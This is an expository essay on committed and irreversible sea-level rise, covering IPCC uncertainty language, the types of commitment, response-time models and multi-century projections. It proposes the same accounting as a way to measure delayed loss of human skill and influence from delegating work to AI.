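# Committed and irreversible sea-level rise as a model for measuring AI lock-in

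## Why the sea keeps rising, and why the question arises for AI

Committed sea-level rise is future rise that past greenhouse gas emissions have already made unavoidable. If all emissions stopped today, the oceans would keep rising for centuries because water and ice respond slowly to warming. Climate scientists estimate how much of this rise will occur by a stated date, and they state how certain they are.

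Artificial intelligence (AI) may also have delayed effects. When an organisation hands decisions to an AI system, its own ability to make them may shrink, and the loss may show only years later. Could people account for these effects the way climate scientists account for delayed sea-level rise? An answer has to start with the sea, where the accounting already exists.

### What raises the sea

Global mean sea level rises when the volume of the ocean grows, either because the water already in it expands or because more water arrives from land. *Ocean, Cryosphere and Sea Level Change* (Fox-Kemper, Hewitt and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard account of both processes. It is a chapter of the Sixth Assessment Report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research for governments.

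Seawater expands as it warms, and the ocean has absorbed about 90% of the extra heat trapped in the atmosphere, as Hamlington, Bellas-Manley and colleagues (2024) note in *The rate of global sea level rise doubled*. The heat enters at the surface, and the slow circulation of the deep ocean takes centuries to spread it downwards, so the deep water is still responding to surface warming from long ago. Fox-Kemper and colleagues expect the ocean to keep gaining heat until at least 2300, even if emissions fall to low levels.

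Glaciers lag for a different reason. A glacier holds its size when new snow replaces the ice it loses. In a warmer climate it loses more than it gains, and it shrinks until its shape fits the new temperature. This takes from a few years to a few hundred, depending on the glacier. Some of the meltwater also refreezes or sits in lakes before it reaches the sea. According to Allan, Arias and colleagues in *Frequently Asked Questions*, a plain-language companion to the same IPCC report, part of the sea-level rise in the early 1900s came from glaciers still adjusting to Northern Hemisphere warming in the 1800s.

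The ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica are the largest store of frozen fresh water and the slowest to respond to warming. They built up over tens of thousands of years of snowfall, and if both melted completely, the sea would rise by about 65 metres. They lose ice by melting at the surface and by sliding into the ocean through fast-flowing ice streams. Floating ice shelves hold back many of these streams, and when warmer seawater thins a shelf, the stream behind it speeds up. Ice sheets this large take hundreds or thousands of years to come into balance with a new temperature, and some of the processes that drain them reinforce themselves once started.

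Water stored on land makes the smallest contribution and hardly fits the pattern. Dams keep water out of the ocean and groundwater pumping adds water to it, and both affect sea level with little delay.

The share of the rise from each source has changed over time. Between 1901 and 2018, expansion accounted for 38% and glaciers for 41%. Allan and colleagues estimate that between 1971 and 2018, expansion accounted for about 50%, glaciers for 22%, Greenland for 13%, Antarctica for 7% and land water for 8%. Both ice sheets are now losing ice faster. Greenland lost an average of 39 billion tonnes a year in 1992–1999 and 243 billion in 2010–2019, while Antarctica's losses rose from 49 billion to 148 billion. According to a list of changes the IPCC drew up for the chapter, the two ice sheets supplied about 35% of the rise between 2006 and 2018. The ice sheets, the part of the system that takes longest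 to adjust and holds by far the most water, are therefore supplying a growing share.

### How fast it has risen

Between 1901 and 2018 the global average sea level rose by about 20 centimetres, faster than in any earlier century of the last three thousand years. Allan, Arias and colleagues (2021) report in *Summary for Policymakers* that the average rate increased from 1.3 millimetres a year between 1901 and 1971 to 1.9 millimetres between 1971 and 2006, and 3.7 millimetres between 2006 and 2018. They judge it very likely that human influence has been the main cause of the rise since at least 1971.

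Satellites have measured the height of the sea surface almost everywhere since 1993, and their record shows the acceleration more directly. Hamlington and colleagues found a total rise of 111 millimetres by the end of 2023. To get the speed at any one moment they fitted a curve to the whole series:

h(t) = ½at² + bt + c

Here h is the height of the sea and t is time in years, counted from the middle of the record in 2008. The constant b is the speed of the rise at that midpoint, 3.3 millimetres a year, and a is the acceleration, 0.08 millimetres a year each year. The speed at time t is b + at, which gives about 2.1 millimetres a year fifteen and a half years before the midpoint and about 4.5 fifteen and a half years after it, at the end of 2023. The first 30 millimetres of rise took twelve years, the next 30 took nine, and the 30 after that took seven and a half.

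These figures have wide margins. At 90% confidence, each of the two speeds could be off by 1.0 millimetre a year in either direction, and the acceleration by 0.06. Short-term swings such as El Niño, which moves water between land and ocean, can also bend the end of the curve. Hamlington and colleagues checked for this by ending the record at successively earlier years, back to 2017. The acceleration stayed between 0.08 and 0.09 every time, which is good reason to think that the doubling is real. Climate Analytics' *Accelerating and 'essentially irreversible' sea-level rise requires renewed climate focus* (2026) describes the press briefing on a United Nations special report that came out on 31 August. At the briefing, the institute's head presented nearly the same speeds, 2.1 millimetres a year for 1992 and 4.5 for 2024.

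Tide gauges and satellites cannot separate sea-level rise by when its cause occurred. The 4.5 millimetres of rise in a recent year include some response to the previous year's warmth and some to the warmth of the 1970s. Extending the curve does not separate them either. Hamlington and colleagues project another 169 millimetres between 2020 and 2050 this way, but that figure combines the rise that past emissions have already set going with the rise that emissions after 2020 will add. The realised change is the rise that has already happened, which instruments can observe. To estimate the rise still to come, scientists need a model of how the system responds and an assumption about what people do next.

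### How the IPCC states its certainty

The IPCC assesses published studies instead of doing its own research, and it uses a fixed vocabulary to report how far those studies can be trusted. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) defined that vocabulary in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, and the Sixth Assessment kept its likelihood scale, which assigns ranges of probability to ordinary words. An outcome is "likely" if its probability is at least 66%, "very likely" if it is at least 90% and "virtually certain" if it is at least 99%. An outcome is "unlikely" if its probability is at most 33%, "very unlikely" if it is at most 10% and "exceptionally unlikely" if it is at most 1%. Between 33% and 66%, it is "about as likely as not".

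"Likely" means only a probability of at least 66%. Under their lowest emission scenario, Fox-Kemper and colleagues project that the sea in 2100 will stand 0.38 metres above its 1995–2014 average, with a likely range of 0.28 to 0.55 metres. There is therefore up to a one-in-three chance that the real figure will fall outside that range. The range also leaves out some ways in which ice sheets might collapse, because scientists understand them too poorly to quantify them.

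Confidence is a separate scale, with five levels from very low to very high. Authors choose a level by judging how good the evidence is and how far the experts and studies agree. Mastrandrea and colleagues say that a level of confidence is not a probability. "High confidence" means that the support for a statement is strong, and it can apply to a statement without a numerical estimate, such as the finding that the sea will go on rising for centuries after 2100. Where the evidence is thin and the experts disagree, authors should write "limited evidence, low agreement" instead of assigning a level.

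The guidance also ranks levels of precision, which will matter later for AI, where data are poor. At the lowest level, authors cannot tell whether a quantity will go up or down, and they should only describe what governs it. At the next, they know the direction but not the size. The higher levels are an order of magnitude, a range, a probability, and a full probability distribution. Authors should be only as precise as the evidence allows. When one finding depends on another, they should judge the two separately, so that a reader can see when a well-supported effect depends on a doubtful cause. Mastrandrea and colleagues also warn that experts tend to underestimate the uncertainty that comes from an incomplete understanding of the system, and to converge on an overconfident view when they talk. They suggest that each author write down a private estimate before the discussion starts.

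### A loss that might be fixed before it shows

Delegation here means giving an AI system a decision or task that people used to handle. A hypothetical company illustrates how the effects of delegation could lag.

A home insurance company employs 20 qualified adjusters, who decide how much to pay for a burst pipe or a burnt roof. Training an adjuster takes four years. Every January two adjusters retire, two trainees qualify and two new trainees start, so the number stays at 20. Then the company gives its routine claims to an AI system and stops taking on trainees, who used to learn on those claims. For three years nobody sees any harm, because claims go through faster and the trainees who started before the change keep qualifying. In the fourth January the managers grow uneasy and go back to hiring two trainees a year. The company still has 20 adjusters that day, but for the next three years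 two adjusters retire each January and no trainees qualify, so the number drops to 18, then 16, then 14. It stays at 14 unless the company trains more people than it used to.

So three years without trainees had already committed the company to losing six adjusters while its headcount still showed no loss. The loss came even though the managers had stopped what was causing it. The example establishes only the arithmetic. Its numbers are made up, and a real company might hire experienced adjusters from a competitor, which would work as long as competitors had not stopped training too. A headcount may also overstate the company's skill, since 20 adjusters who no longer handle routine claims may not be as good at them as they were.

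Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a similar process on the scale of whole societies. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well today because people steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people as workers, customers, taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI comes to do most of this work better and more cheaply, the systems will have much less need for people. People will also lose much of their deliberate influence, because those who earn little have little to spend, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Competition is enough to cause this, without anyone planning it or any AI system seeking power, because firms and states that keep people in charge lose out to those that do not. One system cannot be relied on to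 rescue another, since companies that grow rich by replacing workers can use the money to shape law and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be an effectively irreversible loss of human influence, and possibly human extinction.

They also give two reasons why the loss might stay hidden. The first, which they call anticipatory disinvestment, resembles the insurer's mistake. Once people expect a machine to take over a task, firms and workers stop investing in the skill, even before the machine can do the task properly. The second is that output and incomes could grow while the human share in economic decisions shrinks, so the usual statistics would look healthy.

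Kulveit and colleagues argue from mechanisms and incentives, and do not measure any loss of influence already under way. Their thesis depends heavily on the premise that AI, unlike earlier machines, will replace human thinking across nearly the whole range of work. Their claim that today's institutions are "fairly aligned" with what people want is also open to challenge, and they spend little time defending it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios, including theirs, and identifies their shared assumption that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence bit by bit. But the worry about delayed loss can be justified even if the larger thesis is wrong, because the insurer would run short of adjusters even in a world where humanity kept all its influence.

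Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking measures such as the share of national income that goes to AI and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make. These measures describe the present. The researchers' proposals for early-warning indicators of feedback loops and research into tipping points come closer, but neither would measure the loss that is already on its way.

Climate scientists estimate how much future sea-level rise is already committed. Could an organisation or a society likewise report the loss that its delegation to AI has already locked in but that nobody can yet see, alongside the loss it can observe? No one seems to have published a proposal for applying the method to AI, so the transfer has to be worked out from scratch, starting with what climate scientists assume when they call a rise "already committed".

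## What "already committed" means

The insurer had committed itself to losing only six of its 20 adjusters because its managers started hiring trainees again in the fourth January. If they had never done so, two adjusters would have retired every January without being replaced, and ten years later the company would have lost all 20, even though the past is the same in both cases.

A commitment is therefore the amount of change that would still occur if the driver followed a specified path from today on. Climate scientists have to choose this path, the stopping assumption, before they can calculate anything. Nobody expects the assumption to come true, but it lets them separate the sea-level rise that past emissions will cause from the rise that future emissions will add, which instruments cannot do.

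### The assumptions in the IPCC's glossary

The IPCC's *AR6 WGI AnnexVII*, the glossary for the Sixth Assessment's volume on physical science, defines climate change commitment as "unavoidable future climate change" caused by inertia in geophysical and socio-economic systems. Scientists usually state it as a temperature, but the definition also covers sea level, rainfall and extreme weather. The glossary lists several types of commitment, each with its own assumption about what stops.

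A constant composition commitment assumes that the mix of gases in the atmosphere stays as it is, so the gases keep trapping the same amount of extra energy. The remaining change comes from the parts of the system that are still adjusting, mainly the ocean, the ice and the land surface.

A constant emissions commitment assumes that people keep emitting greenhouse gases at the same rate. The gases then keep building up, and the longer the period covered, the larger the calculated change. The figure therefore has little meaning without an end date, and it resembles a forecast for a world where emissions neither rise nor fall.

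A zero emissions commitment assumes that human emissions stop. In its widest sense, this means emissions of every substance that affects the climate, and the result can be complicated because the substances act over different periods. Sulphate particles from burning coal reflect sunlight and wash out of the air within weeks, so losing them warms the planet. Methane breaks down over about a decade, which cools it, while much of the carbon dioxide stays for centuries. The glossary therefore singles out a narrower version in which only carbon dioxide emissions fall to net zero, meaning that people remove as much as they emit. Scientists need this version to calculate how much more carbon dioxide people can emit before the world passes a given temperature. If the planet kept warming after emissions reached net zero, they would have to set that amount lower.

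The glossary of the IPCC's 2018 special report on 1.5°C of warming has a longer list, which includes a feasible scenario commitment, the change that would follow from the lowest emissions judged achievable. Suppose the insurer's managers had wanted to resume training in the fourth January but needed two more years to find instructors. The company would then have missed five years' worth of newcomers, and its realistic commitment would have been ten adjusters. A feasible scenario commitment is closer to what will happen than a zero emissions commitment, but it depends on a judgment of what is achievable, so people who disagree about politics will disagree about the number. The list also includes the commitment from emissions that existing power plants and other equipment would produce over their expected lifetimes, which raises the same difficulty.

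The Sixth Assessment's physical-science glossary leaves out both of these types, and the glossary of its volume on cutting emissions, the IPCC's *AR6 WGIII Annex I*, keeps only the zero emissions commitment. Both glossaries still attribute commitment partly to socio-economic inertia. The definition therefore counts the slowness of economies and governments, while a zero emissions figure assumes that they can stop emitting overnight. The word "unavoidable" also fits badly, because people could avoid much of a constant composition commitment by emitting less, and even more of a constant emissions commitment.

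*Lost options commitment* (2023) proposes measuring commitment by how far short-term policies reduce the long-term options for staying within a limit, such as no more than three metres of sea-level rise over the next 2,000 years. The IPCC's types of commitment, by contrast, are measured in degrees or metres. The method requires a list of the options people have to begin with, and the result depends heavily on who draws up that list.

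### Warming in the pipeline

People long confused constant composition with zero emissions. Under constant composition, carbon dioxide in the air would stay at its present level, but the surface would keep warming for centuries. The ocean is still taking up heat, which keeps the surface cooler than this much carbon dioxide would eventually make it. As the ocean warms, this cooling effect would fade.

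If carbon dioxide emissions stop, the ocean still catches up, which pushes the temperature up. But seawater and plants keep absorbing carbon dioxide, so the amount in the air falls, which pushes the temperature down. The two effects roughly cancel, so the global temperature stays close to where it was when emissions stopped.

People often called the extra warming under constant composition "warming in the pipeline". The phrase made the warming sound inevitable, and many readers thought it would happen even if emissions stopped immediately. That belief is discouraging and, for carbon dioxide, roughly false. The amount of carbon dioxide in the air can stay constant only if people keep emitting enough each year to replace what the ocean and plants absorb, so the warming in the pipeline included the effect of future emissions.

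The good news about temperature does not apply to sea level, because the deep ocean and ice sheets will still be responding to past warming. Mengel, Nauels and colleagues (2018), in *Committed sea-level rise under the Paris Agreement*, modelled this effect in two sets of futures, all with deep emissions cuts this century. In one, the world reaches net-zero carbon dioxide but still emits some methane and other gases, and the temperature levels off. In the other, people remove enough carbon dioxide to balance those gases as well, and the temperature slowly falls.

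By 2300 the sea is 116 to 164 centimetres above its 2000 level if the temperature levels off, and 73 to 123 centimetres above it if the temperature falls. These ranges cover the middle estimates for the different scenarios in each set. With a level temperature, the sea is still rising by 3.3 to 4.9 millimetres a year in the 2290s, about as fast as it rises now. With a falling temperature, the rise has slowed to 2 millimetres a year or less, and at the low end of the estimates it has nearly stopped. Mengel and colleagues did not calculate the rise committed by past emissions alone, since their scenarios include decades of further emissions. Their results do show that the sea can keep rising for centuries after the temperature levels off.

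### The simplest model of a slow response

A single equation explains why the sea can rise while the temperature stands still:

dS/dt = (Seq − S)/T

S is the current height of the sea, measured from some starting level. Seq is the equilibrium level, where the sea would eventually settle if the temperature stayed as it is. T is the response time in years, and dS/dt is the speed of the rise. The further the sea is below its equilibrium level, the faster it rises, so the rise slows as the gap closes.

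The equation comes from Grinsted, Moore and Jevrejeva (2008), *Reconstructing sea level from paleo and projected temperatures 200 to 2100 AD*. They reasoned that ice melts and the ocean warms faster the further each is from balance. They also assumed that each degree of warming raises the equilibrium sea level by the same number of metres. They considered this assumption safe only for moderate changes like recent ones, because over whole ice ages the relation is nonlinear and the sea may have more than one possible equilibrium.

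If the temperature holds steady, Seq is a fixed number and the equation has an exact solution:

S(t) = Seq − (Seq − S₀) × e^(−t/T)

S₀ is the height at the start and t is the number of years since then. After T years the sea has closed about 63% of the gap, and after another T years it has closed 63% of what was left.

In a toy example, with numbers that are not estimates, the sea has already risen 0.2 metres, its equilibrium rise is 2.5 metres and its response time is 800 years. The realised change is 0.2 metres and the full commitment is the remaining 2.3 metres. The sea rises about 0.2 metres more over the next 75 years (roughly until 2100), 0.7 metres over 275 years (roughly until 2300) and 2.1 metres over 2,000 years. The commitment therefore depends on the horizon, even with the same past and the same stopping assumption.

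The stopping assumption enters through Seq, the equilibrium sea level. The figures above assume a constant temperature. If the planet instead cools a little and the equilibrium drops at once to 1.5 metres, the sea, at 0.2 metres, keeps rising but adds only about 0.4 metres in 275 years. If the planet warms and the equilibrium rises to 3.5 metres, the sea adds almost a metre. The sea can keep rising in a cooling world, as it does in the scenarios of Mengel and colleagues, because a slight cooling lowers the equilibrium but still leaves it above the current sea level.

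The toy model also shows that the present speed of the rise is a poor guide to how much rise is committed. With the numbers above, the sea starts out rising at 2.9 millimetres a year. Halving both the gap and the response time, to 1.15 metres and 400 years, gives the same starting speed. After 75 years the two seas differ by less than a centimetre, too little to tell from tide gauges which is the real one. After 2,000 years one has risen by 2.1 metres and the other by 1.1.

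Grinsted and colleagues faced this problem with real data. They warned that the response time could be much longer than the period covered by measurements, which began for most of the world in the 1800s, and that the measurements alone might not reveal it. So they also used two reconstructions of Northern Hemisphere temperature over roughly 2,000 years and a record of sea level at Amsterdam that starts in 1700. They then ran two million combinations of the model's unknowns and tracked how well each one matched the past. As a test, they fitted the model only to data from before 1990, and they report that it predicted the rate of sea-level rise that satellites measured afterwards well.

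A good match over a few decades is a weaker test of a model than it looks, though, for the reason the toy model illustrates. According to *The Transient Sea Level Response to External Forcing in CMIP6 Models*, complex climate models have the reverse problem. A model can get the final sea level right and the next century wrong, because the sea can approach the same equilibrium at different speeds.

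The equation also uses a single response time, although glaciers, the ocean and each ice sheet have their own. Grinsted and colleagues note that an ice sheet may shrink much faster than it grows, so they limited the equation to a fairly short period in which the sea was mostly rising. They projected a rise of 0.9 to 1.3 metres by the 2090s under a middling emission scenario, far above the 0.18 to 0.59 metres that the IPCC then expected by 2100. RealClimate (2009), a website where climate scientists comment on new research, describes the method as an extension of one that the post's author had published in 2007. The earlier method assumed that the sea responds so slowly that past data could show only its initial rate of rise, and it treated the gap between current and eventual sea level as if it never closed. Neither version can replace a model of the ice. The equation is useful because it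 separates the rise so far, the rise already committed and the time that rise takes to arrive, which people easily confuse.

### Cutting emissions to zero, decade by decade

*Multi-century global and regional sea-level rise commitments from cumulative greenhouse gas emissions* (Nauels, Nicholls and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea of a commitment to actual emissions. Most ordinary projections run to 2100 and assume that people emit greenhouse gases all century, so emissions from the last decades obscure the effect of earlier ones. Isolating the effect of emissions from the 2020s requires removing all later emissions from the scenario.

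They started from five scenarios that the IPCC uses, which range from very rapid emissions cuts to very high emissions. One in the middle of that range is close to what current climate policies would produce. They made nine altered copies of each scenario. In the first copy, emissions of carbon dioxide, methane and the other main greenhouse gases drop to zero at the start of 2020, in the second at the start of 2030, and so on each decade to 2100. With the five originals, this makes 50 pathways. Sulphate and similar pollutants instead fade out over 45 years, because removing their cooling effect in a single year would make the temperature jump and confuse the result.

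A simplified climate model then calculated the temperature and ocean warming for each pathway. A connected sea-level model had separate parts for the ocean's expansion, the glaciers, Greenland, Antarctica and water stored on land. Such models are called emulators because scientists tune them to imitate bigger models that would take far too long to run 50 times over several centuries. Nauels and colleagues ran 600 versions with different plausible settings to express the uncertainty. They stopped at 2300 because there are too few detailed simulations beyond that date for tuning an emulator.

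The table gives the middle estimate of sea level in 2300, in metres above the average for 1995–2014.

| Emissions stop at the start of | Very rapid cuts until then | Roughly current policies until then | Very high emissions until then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 2030 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| 2050 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| 2070 | 0.44 | 0.84 | 1.62 |
| 2090 | 0.44 | 1.08 | 3.02 |

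Emissions up to 2020 have therefore committed the world to about 0.29 metres of sea-level rise by 2300, with a likely range of 0.20 to 0.41, measured from the 1995–2014 average. On the curve that Hamlington and colleagues fitted to the satellite record, the sea was already about 7 centimetres above that average by the end of 2023. So about 7 of the 29 centimetres are realised change, and about 22 are still to come.

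The rise caused by emissions from a particular period can be found by subtraction. If current policies continue until 2050 and emissions then stop, the sea rises 0.58 metres by 2300. Emissions before 2020 account for 0.29 metres of that, so emissions from 2020 to 2050 account for the other 0.29. Subtracting the ends of the likely ranges in the same way gives 0.21 and 0.47, and Nauels and colleagues report the result as 0.3 metres with a likely range of 0.2 to 0.5. If current policies continue until 2090, the total is 1.08 metres, of which emissions after 2020 account for 0.79. Very rapid cuts would hold the total to 0.44 metres, so 0.64 metres of the rise in 2300 still depends on which of these two courses people take.

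Subtraction correctly shows how much sea-level rise would be avoided by stopping emissions at a given date, but it is a poor guide to how much blame each generation deserves. In the table's very high emissions scenario, the decade after 2020 adds 0.1 metres, while the two decades after 2070 add 1.4 metres. Much of the difference comes from the ice sheets, whose losses grow faster than in proportion to the warming. The emissions of the 2070s add so much partly because earlier emissions had already warmed the planet, yet subtraction attributes all of the extra rise to the later emitters.

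The 0.29-metre estimate comes from an emulator that Nauels and colleagues tuned to scenarios in which emissions change gradually and then applied to a sudden stop. They argue that sea level responds too slowly for the suddenness to matter much. They checked the emulator on a Greenland case they had not used for tuning, and it held up. They did not run that test for Antarctica, where the uncertainty is largest, and they call for more systematic testing, particularly of the ice sheets. Their emulator gives figures at the low end of the IPCC's range when emissions are low, and a second emulator gave higher commitments in that case, so the true commitment from past emissions could well exceed 0.29 metres. They are more confident in the differences between pathways than in the absolute levels, because an error in today's starting point affects all the pathways alike.

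The uncertainty grows quickly with emissions. For very high emissions until 2090, the middle estimate is 3 metres, but the top of the 90% range is about 7 metres. Nauels and colleagues built the emulator to include a rapid collapse of Antarctic ice, which scientists consider unlikely but cannot exclude. The range of sea-level rise from emissions up to 2020 is about 30% of what the IPCC projects for 2300 under a low-emission scenario, and less than 10% of what it projects under the highest one.

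Committed rise also varies widely between places. Around many Pacific islands it is about 10% higher than the global average, mainly because meltwater from Antarctica raises the sea more there. In Oslo the land is still rebounding from the weight of ice that melted thousands of years ago. If current policies continued for some years and emissions then stopped, the sea there would be lower in 2300 than it is now, but if emissions did not stop, it would be higher.

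### Other things that "locked in" can mean

Zero emissions is only one of the assumptions behind the phrase "locked in", and scientists and journalists often use the phrase without stating any. According to Allan and colleagues, the sea will rise another 10 to 25 centimetres by 2050 whether or not people reduce emissions. Someone building a harbour wall can treat that rise as committed, but the figure comes from comparing the scenarios that the IPCC considers plausible, which hardly differ by 2050. All of those scenarios include further emissions, so part of the rise will come from gases that nobody has emitted yet. The figure means that no choice under discussion would change the outcome much by 2050. The 0.29 metres for emissions up to 2020 instead assumes zero emissions afterwards, which nobody is proposing.

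The distinction affects what people should do. By 2050, floods that used to strike once in 100 years will strike every year at 20 to 25% of the world's coastal locations, whatever happens to emissions, so towns there have to prepare for them. By 2100, the share will be 60% under low emissions and 80% under high emissions, so cutting emissions still makes a difference. A claim that something is locked in because all scenarios agree depends on which scenarios people consider, and it would fail if someone did something none of them includes.

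Glacier research uses "committed" in another sense. *Glacier preservation doubled by limiting warming to 1.5°C versus 2.7°C* (2025) reports results from eight glacier models in which researchers held the global temperature constant. At today's temperature, glaciers would lose 39% of their 2020 mass (range 15 to 55%), raising the sea by 113 millimetres (range 43 to 204). The stopping assumption is a constant temperature, which appears in none of the IPCC's glossary entries but is close to what would follow from zero carbon dioxide emissions. The horizon is open, since the models ran for several centuries until the glaciers were in balance. In the same models, 53% of the ice would remain if warming stopped at 1.5°C, and 24% if it reached 2.7°C, where current policies lead.

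The largest estimates of committed rise cover the longest periods. Rohling, Haigh and colleagues (2013) note in *A geological perspective on potential future sea-level rise* that during the ice ages the amount of ice on land adjusted to slow changes in the climate. Greenhouse gases have now increased too fast for the ice to adjust, and Rohling and colleagues conclude that this has probably committed the world to more than nine metres of rise in the long term. That is about 30 times the 0.29 metres of Nauels and colleagues, but the two figures are compatible because they use different assumptions and periods. Ice sheets need thousands of years to lose nine metres' worth of water, and the gases would have to remain in the air for long enough, so the nine-metre figure assumes something like constant composition with no end date. The 0.29-metre figure assumes zero emissions and covers only the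 rise up to 2300.

Adding the glaciers' 113 millimetres to the 0.29 metres would be a mistake for the same reason. Nauels and colleagues already include glaciers in their total, and they use a different baseline, an earlier end date, and falling rather than constant temperatures.

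## How far ahead to count, and with what confidence

The insurer's commitment stops growing after three years, because by then the gap in trainees has passed through the staff. The sea takes thousands of years to reach that point, so anyone who publishes a figure for committed rise has to choose when to stop counting.

### One temperature, three horizons

The table gives the sea-level rise, in metres, that Fox-Kemper and colleagues report at three horizons. The 2100 column gives likely ranges above the 1995–2014 average if warming is at the stated level in 2081–2100. The other columns give the rise over 2,000 and 10,000 years if warming peaks at that level.

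| Warming above 1850–1900 | By 2100 | Over 2,000 years | Over 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C | 0.34–0.59 | 2–3 | 6–7 |
| 2°C | 0.40–0.69 | 2–6 | 8–13 |
| 3°C | 0.50–0.81 | 4–10 | 10–24 |
| 4°C | 0.58–0.92 | 12–16 | 19–33 |
| 5°C | 0.69–1.05 | 19–22 | 28–37 |

In 2100, the middle estimate of sea-level rise is 0.44 metres in the 1.5°C world and 0.81 metres in the 5°C world, less than twice as much. After 2,000 years, the sea has risen about eight times as much in the hotter world. A comparison made only in 2100 misses most of this difference, because the ice sheets, which dominate the long-run rise, have barely begun to respond by then. About 2,000 years after emissions cease, the ocean should start to contract slowly as it cools, but the ice sheets will still be shrinking, and under most scenarios the sea goes on rising for 10,000 years.

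Fox-Kemper and colleagues also conclude, with medium confidence, that long-run sea-level rise is not proportional to warming, partly because ice sheets have thresholds beyond which they lose ice much faster. The 2,000-year range is 4–10 metres at 3°C of warming and 12–16 metres at 4°C. The IPCC's previous assessment, in 2013, had estimated a rise of 1 to 3 metres per degree.

### Two models and three warm periods

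The figures for 2,000 and 10,000 years come from two studies that simulated the physical processes, Clark et al. (2016) and Van Breedam et al. (2020). Fox-Kemper et al. combined the two sets of results into one range for each temperature. Only the 2016 study included 1.5°C of warming, and it gave 2.3 to 3.1 metres over 2,000 years. This range, in the top row of the table, is narrow because it comes from a single study, and it would probably widen if others ran the same case. The two studies also differ on how much of the water comes from Greenland and how much from Antarctica, which is a reason to trust their totals a little less.

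For the IPCC, Fox-Kemper and colleagues checked the two studies and two further sets of model results against evidence from periods when the Earth was naturally warm for thousands of years. In the Last Interglacial, about 125,000 years ago, the world was 0.5 to 1.5°C warmer than in 1850–1900, and the sea was probably 5 to 10 metres higher than today. The models give a rise within that range, 6 to 7 metres over 10,000 years for 1.5°C. In the Mid-Pliocene, about three million years ago, the world was 2.5 to 4°C warmer and the sea 5 to 25 metres higher, which also agrees with the models. The upper limit comes from the Early Eocene, some 50 million years ago, when the world was 10 to 18°C warmer, there were no ice sheets, and the sea was 70 to 76 metres higher.

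Checks against past warm periods are easy to pass because almost any model would fit a range of 5 to 25 metres. The Earth's orbit and the extra warming at the poles also differed from today's. Ice had millennia to adjust in those periods, so the evidence mainly tests the 10,000-year figures and gives little indication of how much of the rise arrives in the first 2,000 years. Fox-Kemper and colleagues call the evidence a weak constraint and label the figures at both horizons "medium agreement, limited evidence".

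### Knowing how much but not when

For some questions, confidence rises as the horizon gets longer. Under very high emissions, the likely range for sea-level rise by 2100 ends at 1.01 metres. Fox-Kemper and colleagues have high confidence that the sea will pass that height over centuries to millennia in any scenario with further warming, but they cannot say how soon. Some of the least understood ways for Antarctic ice to collapse would greatly change how fast the sea rises over a century or two but would hardly change the total after several millennia.

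Sea-level projections can also give the dates at which the sea is likely to pass a given height. It is likely to pass one metre between about 2150 and some time after 2300 under low emissions, and between about 2100 and 2150 under very high emissions. A port authority that knows its quays will fail at one metre can use dates like these more easily than a range of heights for a year it did not choose.

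Confidence is also fairly high over the next few decades. Felicity McCormack of Monash University and colleagues examined the Antarctic projections behind the Sixth Assessment in a June 2026 *Nature* study. According to Anadolu's *Antarctic ice loss predictable through mid-century, offering planners crucial window* (2026), they found that the present rate of ice loss predicts Antarctica's contribution to sea-level rise well until about 2055, whichever model or emission scenario they used.

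R&D World's *Reservoir time* attributes this to the characteristic time the edge of the ice sheet takes to respond to a change in its surroundings. This time resembles the response time T in the simple equation for sea level, except that every basin has its own. It is 11 years on the Antarctic Peninsula, 53 years in the fast-melting Amundsen Sea sector and 330 to 485 years in basins at the centre of the continent. Feedbacks dominate later in the century, so today's rate of loss becomes too weak a predictor to use around 2080 and is almost no guide by 2100. McCormack and colleagues conclude that their result rules out the IPCC's most extreme case for 2050. They worked from existing projections, so a process missing from all the models could still make that conclusion wrong.

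A second *Nature* journal paper that year, led by Yucheng Lin of City University of Hong Kong, estimated how much Antarctic ice loss is already committed by 2100. The researchers used machine learning to analyse ice-sheet simulations and kept those that agree with satellite measurements since 2002. They found at least a 92% probability that Antarctica will lose ice this century even with the deepest emission cuts they considered, according to Último Segundo's *Degelo na Antártida pode diminuir com menos emissões de gases* (2026). That is "very likely" on the IPCC's scale, whereas Fox-Kemper and colleagues had called continued loss only "likely". "Committed" here means the loss happens even in the most favourable scenario. That scenario still includes some future emissions, so the figure is not a zero-emissions commitment.

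The size of the loss is much less certain than its direction. *Committed Antarctic Ice Sheet mass loss* (Lin, 2026) puts the high end at 25 centimetres by 2100 under very high emissions. Of more than 20 modelling assumptions, three affected the result most: how the large ice shelves respond to a warmer ocean, how easily ice slides over bedrock, and how fast the sea and air around Antarctica warm. Lin also lists processes that today's simulations leave out, including the cracking of ice and changes in the water beneath it. The 92% was calculated from simulations that lack these processes, so the true probability could be higher or lower.

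Projections are most uncertain after 2100. ICCI's *Today's Emissions Choices Cause Stark Differences in Future Sea-Level Rise from Antarctica* (2025) summarises a study led by Violaine Coulon and Ann Kristin Klose, in which the emission scenarios differ little before 2100 and diverge sharply afterwards. Under very high emissions, Antarctica alone raises the sea by up to 6 metres by 2300. Under low emissions, its contribution is between −0.1 and +1.7 metres, according to PIK's *Antarctica's future beyond 2100*, where a negative number means that the ice sheet gains more from snowfall than it loses. Klose and Coulon report that over several millennia, even the warming on a low-emission path may cause Antarctica to lose enough ice to raise the sea by up to 6 metres. Counting only to 2300 may therefore make the low-emission outcome look much safer than it is.

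### Two ranges for the same year

The Sixth Assessment gives two ranges for sea-level rise because some ice processes are poorly understood. The main one, the likely range, includes only processes that scientists can project with at least medium confidence, and the other adds processes they can project only with low confidence.

Marine ice cliff instability is the most consequential of these. When a floating ice shelf breaks away, it can leave a cliff of ice in the sea. If the cliff is too tall to bear its own weight, it collapses and exposes another behind it that may be taller, and the retreat could then continue far inland. Scientists have some evidence that this can happen but little agreement on when it would start or how fast it would go.

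For the wider range, Fox-Kemper and colleagues used results from a model that includes these collapsing cliffs and from structured expert judgement, in which specialists state their own probabilities and an analyst pools them. They then combined all the methods into a p-box (short for probability box), which runs from the lowest of the methods' lower ends to the highest of their upper ends. Unlike a likely range, the p-box has no stated probability of containing the true value.

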